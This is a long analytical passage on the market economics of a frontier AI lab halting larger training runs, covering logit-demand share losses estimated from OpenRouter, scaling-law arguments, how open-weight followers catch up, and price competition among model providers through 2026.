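To predict what would happen to a lab that stopped training larger models, Zhang and colleagues use logit demand, a standard model of consumer choice. Each buyer gives every AI model a score, which rises with capability, falls with price and includes a random element for personal taste. The buyer then picks the model with the highest score. Across many buyers, this gives each model a weight, and its market share is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

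The parameter θ (theta) measures how sensitive demand is to a model's capability. Raising capability by one standard deviation multiplies the model's weight by e^θ. The economists estimate θ at 2.74 for buyers on OpenRouter, so a model that is one standard deviation better than an otherwise identical one has about 15 times its weight.

Now suppose that one lab freezes its models while everyone else improves. Let all the weights add up to 100, of which the frozen lab has 27. If everyone else's weight rises by 1 percent, the total goes from 100 to 100.73, because only 73 of the 100 grew. The frozen lab's share therefore drops by about 0.73 percent. Its share always falls at the rate at which the others' weights grow, multiplied by one minus its own share. The others' weights grow at θ times the speed of the frontier, so:

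share lost per year = θ × (1 − own share) × growth of the frontier.

The result is in log points, which measure proportional change. A fall of x log points leaves e^(−x) of the original, so a fall of 0.7 leaves about half.

The most capable model on the market improved by 1.03 standard deviations a year. Zhang and colleagues consider a market in which three leading developers each hold 27 percent and an outside option holds the remaining 19 percent. If only one developer stops training larger models, the formula gives a loss of 2.74 × 0.73 × 1.03, or about 2.07 log points a year. At that rate, the lab would keep about 13 percent of its original share after a year. A single model version loses share faster, because it also loses customers to its own maker's newer models.

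This number is a prediction, since no lab has stopped training larger models to test it. The formula behind it has done fairly well where the economists could check it. Across the twelve uses on OpenRouter, actual losses were 96 percent of what the formula predicted, with no adjustment to fit the data. For versions released after the period they used to estimate θ, the figure was 103 percent, with a margin of error from 63 to 138 percent. The clear failure was translation, where the formula predicted a loss of about 3 percent a week and the actual loss was zero. Because of the margin of error in θ alone, a lab that stopped while its rivals continued could keep anywhere from 7 to 22 percent of its share.

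### Stopping alone and stopping together

If every proprietary lab stops, their models no longer lose share to one another. Only the outside option keeps improving, so only its 19 percent of the weights grows. The formula becomes 2.74 × 0.19 × 1.03, or about 0.53 log points a year, which leaves each lab with about 59 percent of its share after one year.

The lab's models are equally out of date in both cases, but it keeps 59 percent if its rivals stop too and 13 percent if they don't. It can't get the 59 percent by acting alone, so it has a reason to wait for its rivals before stopping. If customers left mainly for free or open-weight models, the lab would lose about as much whether or not its rivals stopped, and it would have no reason to wait.

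Both percentages are based on the first day's rate continuing for a year, so they understate the labs' losses. A frozen lab's losses speed up as it shrinks, because more of the market belongs to models that are still improving. They also speed up as the outside option grows. The following results are for a lab that begins with 27 percent, with shares changing as the logit model implies. They assume that the outside option improves as fast as the frontier did throughout.

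| | The two rivals keep training | The two rivals stop |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab keeps training** | 27% of the market | 55% |
| **The lab stops** | 2% | 7% |

The lab now keeps 8 percent of its original share if it stops alone and 25 percent if its rivals stop too. Whatever its rivals do, it has a far larger share if it trains. The temptation to cheat is greatest when the others have stopped, because a lab that secretly kept training would have 55 percent of the market instead of 7. These incentives are the start of a prisoner's dilemma, although market share doesn't include the cost of training.

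The other half of the dilemma, that the labs would do better by stopping together, seems less certain. Three labs that race each keep 27 percent of the market, compared with 7 percent each if all three stop. They would prefer the joint stop only if it saved them a great deal on training. In the two-lab market, cheap open-weight models could cancel the gain from a joint stop, and these figures suggest they could do so within a year.

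The result depends on who the outsiders are and how fast they would improve with nobody ahead of them. In the estimate, the 19 percent consists of free tiers, models without benchmark scores and many small models. Paid open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, mostly count as part of the market that stops, though their developers might well refuse to. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that by July 2026 closed models from the four leading US labs handled only 23 percent of OpenRouter's traffic. If only those four labs stopped and the other 77 percent kept improving at the old pace, each would lose about 2.17 log points a year and keep 11 percent of its share after one year. A lab with a quarter of the four labs' traffic would keep 7 percent if it stopped alone, so on these numbers an agreement among the four would barely help them.

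That is close to the worst case, because cheap models make up more of the traffic than of the revenue, and outsiders who learn from the leading labs' models would probably slow down if the leaders stopped. If the outsiders started with their original 19 percent share and improved at half the frontier's old pace, the labs' first-day rate of loss would be 0.27 log points a year, which leaves 76 percent after a year. If the outsiders stopped improving, the labs would lose nothing to them. But between early 2024 and spring 2026, the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a change of that size would double the outsiders' share to 39 percent and raise the labs' rate of loss in a joint stop from 0.53 to 1.09 log points a year, which leaves about a third after a year.

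### Share and dollars

A shrinking share of a growing market can still bring in a lot of revenue. Paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Of the frontier versions that Zhang and colleagues tracked from launch, 28 were still on sale a year later. The median one had lost more than 90 percent of its share, but its revenue had fallen by only 8 percent. These figures exclude versions that labs withdrew sooner, which had faded faster. Under a different definition, which counts a version as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth of the models that arrived in the same week, the fall in revenue is 39 percent.

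OpenRouter also grew faster than the labs. Anthropic's total revenue was growing about 4.5-fold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. In a market growing at those rates, the typical frontier version's revenue would fall 67 to 78 percent in its first year.

The same adjustment reduces the estimated revenue loss for a lab that stops alone. A lab that kept 13 percent of its share, in a market that grew to three to four and a half times its size, would have 38 to 57 percent of its original revenue after a year. If it kept 8 percent, as in the version of the calculation where shares change, it would have roughly 24 to 36 percent. Either loss would be a disaster for most companies, but it would be slower than the collapse within two months that Patel described to Amodei.

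Market growth can offset a lab's lost share only while that growth continues. A lab losing 2.07 log points of share a year would need the market to grow almost eightfold every year to keep its revenue level. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by American businesses that use the payments company Ramp rose just 1.65 percent in October 2026. At that rate, the market would grow 22 percent in a year, and a lab that stopped alone would keep about 15 percent of its revenue. One month of data from one payments company is weak evidence, but it is also not safe to assume that the labs' revenue will grow as fast in 2027 as it did in 2025. If the labs stopped together, that could itself slow the market's growth, because some of the new spending comes from people who had no use for the older models.

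### Customers who are slower to leave

People choose OpenRouter partly because it makes switching between models easy. The rates at which models lose customers there therefore apply to revenue from customers who can easily switch, and a frontier lab earns much of its money elsewhere. The data exclude companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the labs' own apps.

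Demirer and colleagues studied more established businesses using records from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that sells access to models. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of the firms on Azure used only one model in a given month, down from over three quarters two years earlier. Most of the firms that used several models still used one for more than 90 percent of their usage, which the economists interpret as experimenting with the others. By contrast, Fradkin found that popular coding and chat apps on OpenRouter divided their work among several models.

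A firm that uses one model at a time can still switch models. When GPT-4o reached Azure in May 2024, the share of firms using the two most popular older models fell immediately and steeply. But OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure in those years, so these firms were quickly adopting a better model from a supplier they already had. This doesn't show how quickly they would have left OpenAI for a rival with a better model.

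Contracts seem to do little to keep customers. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites reporting that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract. The work of switching models is a more serious obstacle. A bank that has spent months checking one model's answers must check the new model's answers too. Zhang and colleagues expect such customers to migrate more slowly than OpenRouter's, but point out that testing a new model costs about the same regardless of how much a company uses it. Heavy users recover that cost within weeks, so they have more reason to switch than light users, who may never bother. A lab that stopped training larger models might therefore lose some of its largest accounts first.

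Some customers also stay with a model that costs more and scores lower on benchmarks. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60 percent on a coding benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73 percent, yet Claude remained more popular in the coding apps that Fradkin examined. He suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, or that its brand or its fit with particular coding tools kept people using it. *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter's own study of 100 trillion tokens, describes a split between businesses that pay high prices for critical work and hobbyists who favor cheaper models. Many nearly free models attract hardly any users.

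Such preferences may not last. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, even though open models were far cheaper and performed almost as well. Less than a year later, the four leading US labs' share was 23 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 80 percent includes closed models from every developer. The US labs' usage was also still rising in absolute terms. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reasonably concludes that switching costs delay customers from leaving but don't prevent it once the difference in price and performance is large enough.

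Firms that already had ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating about four times as much text with it by March 2026, according to OpenAI figures that Peterson cites. This suggests that existing customers are spending more, which is a good sign for OpenAI. But OpenAI kept giving them better models during that time, so the growth doesn't show whether they would have stayed with an unchanged one.

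The evidence is weakest for consumers. Zhang and colleagues reason that an old version loses consumer traffic at least as quickly as it does on OpenRouter, because labs usually make a new model the default in their own apps on release day. But users moved to a new model this way are still the lab's customers. None of these marketplace studies observes the people whose behavior would show whether consumers would leave ChatGPT if OpenAI had nothing new to offer. Amodei's guess that very few consumers would care about better biochemistry suggests that most would not leave quickly.

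A lab's total loss therefore depends heavily on its mix of customers. Suppose that half of its revenue comes from buyers like OpenRouter's, and the other half from customers who leave at a fifth of the speed. If the lab stopped training larger models while its rivals continued, in a market that isn't growing, it would keep 13 percent of the first half and 66 percent of the second, or about 39 percent overall. It would keep 56 percent if the slower customers never left, and 13 percent if they left as fast as the others.

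## Training studies: whether staying ahead takes larger models, and how rivals catch up

If the estimates from OpenRouter hold, a lab that stopped improving its models would lose most of its market share within a year. But a lab could freeze only its training budget and keep releasing new versions. How much market share it would lose then depends on how much AI progress comes from larger training runs.

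### What a larger run buys

A model's loss measures how far off its predictions of text are. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, express the relation between loss and computation as

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155),

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Nobody can fully predict human writing, so 1.7 of the loss remains however much a lab spends. A tenfold increase in computation removes 30 percent of the rest. The next tenfold increase costs ten times as much and removes only another 21 percent of the original amount. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out from a similar law that a lab must multiply its training computation by about 90 to halve a model's error rate.

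Labs have other ways to improve a model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and data make the same amount of computation 2.8 times as effective each year. A dollar also buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year. A lab can do more reinforcement learning, the practice on tasks that follows pretraining, or spend more on inference by letting the model reason at length before it answers. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) links about half of the recent progress on a test of graduate-level science questions to higher spending per answer. Even a lab that had stopped training could spend more on inference, but it would pay again for every answer, and the gains eventually flatten.

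Suppose one lab freezes its training budget while its rivals' budgets grow 3.57-fold a year, the rate in *Meek Models*. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would still multiply the frozen lab's effective computation by 3.9 each year, while its rivals' would grow 14-fold. Broad measures of capability tend to rise by the same amount each time computation is multiplied by a given factor. Because 14 is close to 3.9 squared, the frozen lab would improve at roughly half its rivals' pace. In the market with three leading developers, a lab that stopped improving its models kept 13 percent of its share after a year. The lab with the frozen budget would keep about 37 percent.

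That may be too generous. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that training computation at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithms shared by all developers made that computation only 7.5 times more effective. On those figures, the lab with a frozen budget would improve at little more than a third of the frontier's pace and keep about 27 percent of its share. The study also finds that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. A lab with unusually good private methods could therefore hold its budget steady for longer than the average suggests.

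### Smaller runs in 2025, larger ones in 2026

Each earlier GPT generation took roughly a hundred times the computation of the one before. To continue that growth, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining. Instead, OpenAI released it in August 2025 with less pretraining than GPT-4.5.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written that autumn, gives two reasons for their absence. First, OpenAI needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments. It had around 500,000 at the start of the year, according to Josh You of Epoch AI, and a training run of 10^27 operations would have used about half of them for three months. Second, labs had found that reinforcement learning gave comparable improvements for a tiny fraction of the cost.

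Epoch AI also gives a commercial reason for OpenAI's choice of a smaller model. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI had to release something better quickly. It didn't have time for a longer pretraining run, and the quickest way was to put more refinement into a smaller model.

Estimates from Epoch AI show that the size of a training run and the quality of the model can be only loosely related. Epoch measures quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

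| Model | Released | Training computation (trillion trillion operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took more than seven times as much computation to train as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower. The margins of error on the last four scores overlap, and Epoch AI calls its computation figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. But DeepSeek came within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the computation, and estimation error is unlikely to explain a difference in computation that large. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result, and that spending money, though costly, is easier than improving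 algorithms.

The lull in pretraining didn't last, partly because reinforcement learning became expensive too. Transformer reported that reinforcement learning was approaching pretraining in cost, and that Epoch AI's researchers doubted it could keep growing so fast for much more than a year. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. 吕 (2026) reported in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that this was OpenAI's largest training project so far, using more than 100,000 chips for pretraining at a data centre in Texas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

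The evidence is less direct for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the other leading model of late 2026. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. That figure includes the cost of serving customers, however. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months, which is probably too fast for each to have had its own long pretraining run unless the runs overlapped.

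Larger training runs therefore seem to matter over years, while refining existing models supplies much of the improvement between runs. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, even with the lull. A lab that skipped one large run might stay competitive for some months, as OpenAI did in 2025, but skipping two would be much harder.

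### How a follower closes the gap

A rival can start catching up as soon as a leader's release shows that something is possible. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first model trained to reason at length, and several labs had their own version within months. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1 130 days behind the best closed models at its release. Epoch AI guesses that R1 took about a tenth of o1's computation.

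The follower's researchers must then work out how the leader did it. They read published papers, talk to people at other labs, hire some of them, and reconstruct the rest by experiment. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little about it was public.

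Waiting also makes a training run cheaper. At the rates of improvement Gundlach and colleagues use for chips and algorithms, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $255 million after one year and $65 million after two.

The follower can save more by distillation, training its own model on the leader's outputs. About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil R1, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, of distilling its models. The follower still has to do some reinforcement learning itself, because models learn to reason across many kinds of task largely through trial and error.

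Epoch AI concluded that all this probably couldn't make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computation. Smaller labs have no advantage in inventing better methods, because testing an idea takes a lot of computation and richer labs can pay for the best researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Copying other labs' methods helps more, but large labs copy small ones too, and staff move in both directions. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed their need for research.

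Distillation favours the follower. Epoch AI estimates that it can cut the computation needed for broadly similar performance several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. One of Epoch's better examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much data as they did. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation alone probably saved less.

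Distillation works less well as the follower's model gets smaller. R1 scored 72 percent on a set of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent. A distilled model may also do well on familiar benchmarks but worse on other work. And a leader can keep its strongest model private, so followers can learn only from its older ones.

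Original invention is the only one of these routes that can take a follower past the leader. If all the leaders stopped training larger models, followers could close most of the remaining gap by imitation, but would then have to do their own research with far less computation than the leaders have. For example, Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest US one.

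### How many months behind

The most recent measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models is from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an Artificial Analysis index that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so Chinese developers led American ones in open-weight models by about three months.

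Earlier measurements of general capability gave similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same four-month figure from Mozilla.

These lags are short partly because of the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can see, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune their models to questions they have seen, so the longer lag is probably closer to what customers would find on their own work.

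Followers are also further behind in some skills than in others. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models' cybersecurity skills in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI institute estimated a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

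This method can make the gap look smaller than it is, because it measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model had already reached 60. Similarly, Kimi's score of 337 in December compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2.

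The lag also grows every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind a month later, though it had become no worse. Labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

These measurements suggest that if a lab stopped training, free alternatives would match its last model in three to ten months. The other frontier labs would overtake it much sooner, since frontier labs' best models are usually close in capability.

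### Whether small developers will converge on the leaders

Gundlach and colleagues predict that the advantage of spending more will eventually fade. Their model has a leader whose training budget grows 3.57-fold every year and a follower that spends $1,000 a year forever. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips and better algorithms. If the part of the loss that training can remove starts at 1 for both, the gap between them after t years is

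gap = 3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t).

The gap grows for a little over three years and peaks at 0.24. After ten years it has fallen to 0.10, even though the leader is by then spending over 300,000 times as much as the follower. After 20 years it is about 0.01. With an older estimate of the scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years.

The researchers' own check against real models was inconclusive. The best cheap-to-run models had been catching up with the best models overall. But when the researchers compared models by number of weights, a rough stand-in for training computation, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. They are also uncertain whether the prediction holds for reinforcement learning or for models trained on data that other models write. Their formula describes models imitating a fixed body of human text, from which they can learn only a limited amount.

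A year later, Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes the three earlier researchers, narrowed the prediction. They proved that the gap eventually disappears on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test scored out of 100. It usually persists or grows on measures without one.

A follower's model can gain on a leader's by one measure while falling further behind by another. Suppose the leader's model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, and the follower's 98 percent. The leader's model then has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, while the follower's has the same chance of finishing a 34-step task. Later, both halve their error rates, to 0.5 and 1 percent. The difference in accuracy has shrunk from one percentage point to half a point. But the leader's model now has an even chance at 138 steps and the follower's at 69, so the difference in task length has doubled.

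Which measure matters depends on the customer. Someone who needs a fixed job done reliably will eventually find a cheap model good enough, while someone who wants to hand over longer and longer projects will keep paying for the best one. This may be why OpenRouter users kept using old models for translation but quickly stopped using them for programming. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the commercial case for larger training runs depends on which kind of improvement the labs can charge for.

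The record scores of November 2026 fit the later version of the theory better than the original one. Epoch AI reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied it. The index has no ceiling, and scores rise roughly with the logarithm of training computation, so the theory predicts a lasting gap on it. Leaders have little room left to improve on tests that do have a ceiling. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, so followers can match that score but barely beat it.

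The original prediction concerns a developer whose budget never grows, but the Chinese labs' budgets have been growing, so neither the records nor the steady lag properly tests it. Epoch AI suspects that these labs' disadvantage in computation has stayed about the same, which would explain why they have neither caught up nor fallen far behind.

### Whether second place pays better

If imitation is this cheap, a company might do better by letting a rival go first. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run and earns $250 million a month from the model while nobody can match it, as in Amodei's example. A follower trains an equally good model three months later. Cheaper chips and better algorithms have lowered its cost by then, and if distillation cuts the remaining cost by a factor of four, the follower pays about $180 million. It saves about $820 million, while the leader earns $750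 million from its head start. If both earn the same from then on, the follower is ahead by about $70 million. If the lag is four months instead, the leader is ahead by about $160 million.

The measured lags are close to that break-even point, so the objection is serious. However, the example makes followers look better off than they are by leaving out their spending on experiments, and it does the same for leaders by assuming that only one of them is at the top.

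Several analysts have made versions of this objection. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that the American strategy of relying on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, whereas they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work.

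A lab that follows the leaders has many competitors, however. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier labs in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China. A follower that publishes its weights also competes with every company that has the hardware to run them, so it can't charge much more than the cost of computation. *The Price of Progress* found that open models offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models held most of the top end, where a lab can charge more. A frontier lab that chose to follow would give up the less crowded part of the market, and would probably still have to pay the salaries and data-centre contracts it had agreed to as a leader.

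Followers also depend on another lab to advance first. If every lab waited for another to pay for the next advance, there would be nothing new to copy, and the first lab to train a better model would have no rivals at the top of the market. The fast-follower strategy can therefore work for some companies but not for all. It also requires training new models, so a lab that stopped training them altogether could not follow it.

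The gap could widen if AI speeds up AI research. Labs with more computation can run more copies of the best models as researchers, so they could pull away even if their advantage in computation stayed the same. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains from using AI in research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic based on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

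The faster the frontier moves, the further behind the same delay leaves a lab. The best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by about 14 points a year, or nearly five points every four months. At twice that speed, it would rise by more than nine points in four months. Followers can also use AI in their research, including the leaders' public models, and the whole industry may speed up together. But the leaders can use their strongest models for research before anyone else has access to them. A frontier lab that stopped training would lose that advantage as its models aged, and would find it harder to catch up if it later resumed.

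## Price records: whether rivals undercut a lab that stands still

The usual argument is that customers leave a lab that has stopped training larger models because a rival sells the same capability for less. Price records confirm that a fixed level of capability gets cheaper very quickly, but this rarely happens because sellers cut the price of a model they already sell.

### Cheaper for the same result, dearer at the frontier

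Labs quote one price per million input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher price per million output tokens, which it writes. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses, and those two factors can move in opposite directions.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues calculated the total cost of running each model on a benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens it used by the lowest price any seller charged, which they found in archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. After excluding every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, they estimated that the cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. On a test of software repairs, they estimated a 4.7-fold annual fall, but with only 13 data points they can't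 rule out that the cost rose.

Over the same period, the cost of running each benchmark's record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the best available answer costs ten times more. OpenAI's o3 was an extreme case, costing about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on a set of visual puzzles. Each benchmark had only five to seven record holders, so the exact rate is doubtful, but more recent usage also suggests that the best models are using more computation. Zhang and colleagues report that coding agents on OpenRouter used about 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October.

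A model with a higher price per token can still be cheaper to use. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) compares Anthropic's figures for two models on a coding test. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but it averaged $12.82 per task at its maximum effort. Fable got nearly the same score for $6.72 at a lower effort setting. At its own maximum effort, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting down.

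Estimates of how fast prices fall differ widely. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted 62 launch prices and other milestones from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers. Input prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, while flagship prices followed no steady trend. Zhang and colleagues instead used a hedonic index, which statistically compares the prices of models with the same capability, speed and other features at different dates. The table applies each estimate to something that costs $10 today.

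| Estimate | What it tracks | Fall per year | Price after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | Cost of a fixed score | 91% | $0.86 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science | Cost of a fixed score | 81% | $1.88 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, software | Cost of a fixed score | 79% | $2.14 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Price per token at fixed capability | 71% | $2.90 |
| Du, economy tier | Price per token within the tier | 47% | $5.33 |
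| Du, middle tier | Price per token within the tier | 36% | $6.38 |

Du's rates are slower mainly because the tiers depend partly on price. If a new model matches last year's $3 model but sells for $0.30, it counts as another economy model, and the middle tier shows no fall. The tiers are also inconsistent, since GPT-4 is both an example of a flagship and an early point in the middle tier's decline. When Du holds quality fixed, using a rough quality score, the cost falls 99.3 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, or about sixfold a year, well within the range Gundlach and colleagues found.

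They disagree more seriously about why the newest models are expensive. Du attributes the high price of reasoning models to market power, citing DeepSeek's price of $0.55 per million input tokens for R1 when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Gundlach and colleagues emphasise larger models and longer reasoning. Both explanations could be right. Cost alone can't easily explain the gap between $0.55 and $15, but a price per token doesn't reflect how many more tokens a reasoning model uses.

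*The Price of Progress* reports that prices fall fastest for the highest-scoring models, its most worrying result for a lab that stops training larger ones. On the science questions, the cost of matching the highest-scoring group fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. A frontier model that its owner had just stopped improving would start in the highest-scoring group.

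### Better models at similar prices

The hedonic index compares different models over time, so Zhang and colleagues also built an index that tracks the prices of the same versions from week to week. This index fell by 14 percent a year when all versions were weighted equally, but rose by 11 percent a year when weighted toward heavily used versions, largely because Google and DeepSeek each raised a low introductory price after a model had become popular. In a given month, developers changed the list price of fewer than one in twenty closed models.

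So the 71 percent fall comes almost entirely from new models. OpenAI's prices are an example. According to Du, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 that November, GPT-4o cost $5 in May 2024 and GPT-4.1 cost $2 in April 2025. Each of these drops came with a new model, and together they cut the price 15-fold in 25 months, or about 73 percent a year.

Zhang and colleagues found that price changes on older models also explain almost none of the market share that a typical frontier version loses in its first year. Most of that share went to rivals' newer versions. The average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year, far less than the price of a fixed level of capability. Customers evidently used much of the improvement to get better models instead of lower prices.

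Rivals can therefore take customers from a lab that stands still by selling something better for about the same price, so "undercut" is mostly the wrong word for how the lab would lose them. The lab would have no particular price cut to match.

Some of the evidence suggests a larger role for price competition. Because open-weight models sell for close to the cost of computation, Gundlach and colleagues reason that any faster fall in the price of closed models probably reflects shrinking mark-ups. On the mathematics test, costs fell 11.7-fold a year across all models and 4.7-fold among open ones. On the science questions, the two rates were close, at 5.3 and 4.6. The margins of error overlap on both tests. Even if mark-ups did shrink, labs could have lowered them by launching cheaper models. Neither set of records would show a price war over the discounts that large companies negotiate.

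### Where sellers compete directly on price

Price competition is most direct when several companies sell the same open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues looked at 43 open-weight models sold by both the developer and at least two outside hosts. The developer typically charged 3.7 times as much as the cheapest host. DeepSeek charged only about 11 percent more than the cheapest host and Moonshot about 23 percent more, while Alibaba charged nearly six times as much. Prices for the same model presumably differ because buyers also care about speed, reliability and whom they trust with their data.

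No outside company can do this to a closed model without permission, because only the lab has the weights. The nearest equivalent to a closed model is an open-weight model of similar capability, which usually comes out some months later. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, puts the typical closed model at 5.6 times the price of the typical open one. It found no clear change in that ratio since 2023, but its margin of error is so wide that the ratio could have nearly doubled every year. It does not adjust for capability, so part of the price difference is due to many closed models being better.

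Two episodes involving DeepSeek gave the industry its reputation for price wars. In May 2024 the company released V2 at $0.14 per million input tokens, and Du credits this release with setting off price competition between Chinese and American developers. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the same month and the much cheaper GPT-4o mini, at $0.15, in July. In Du's statistical test, the trend in prices changed most in May 2024. But searching many possible dates for the largest change makes any break look more certain than it is, and the sample has only 16 prices from before that date.

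The second episode was the release of R1 in January 2025, at a price 96 percent below o1's. Over the eight weeks from 20 January, Zhang and colleagues counted only 17 price cuts among 246 paid models on OpenRouter, although this should have been the clearest case if cheap rivals force incumbents to cut their prices. DeepSeek made five of the cuts and Meta three. The models whose prices were furthest above DeepSeek's became 9 percent cheaper on average, and those with the smallest gap became 5 percent more expensive. Meanwhile, OpenAI released o3-mini at $1.10, well below o1's price, and GPT-4.5 at $75, far above it.

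### The price war of 2026

Labs have recently been more willing to cut the price of a model already on sale. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model for inexpensive work, by 80 percent on 30 July 2026, five weeks after announcing it. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, without the cut. Stenlund (2026), in *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, a Swedish report that draws on the Financial Times, also links that summer's price cuts to DeepSeek and Moonshot winning business customers in the United States and Europe.

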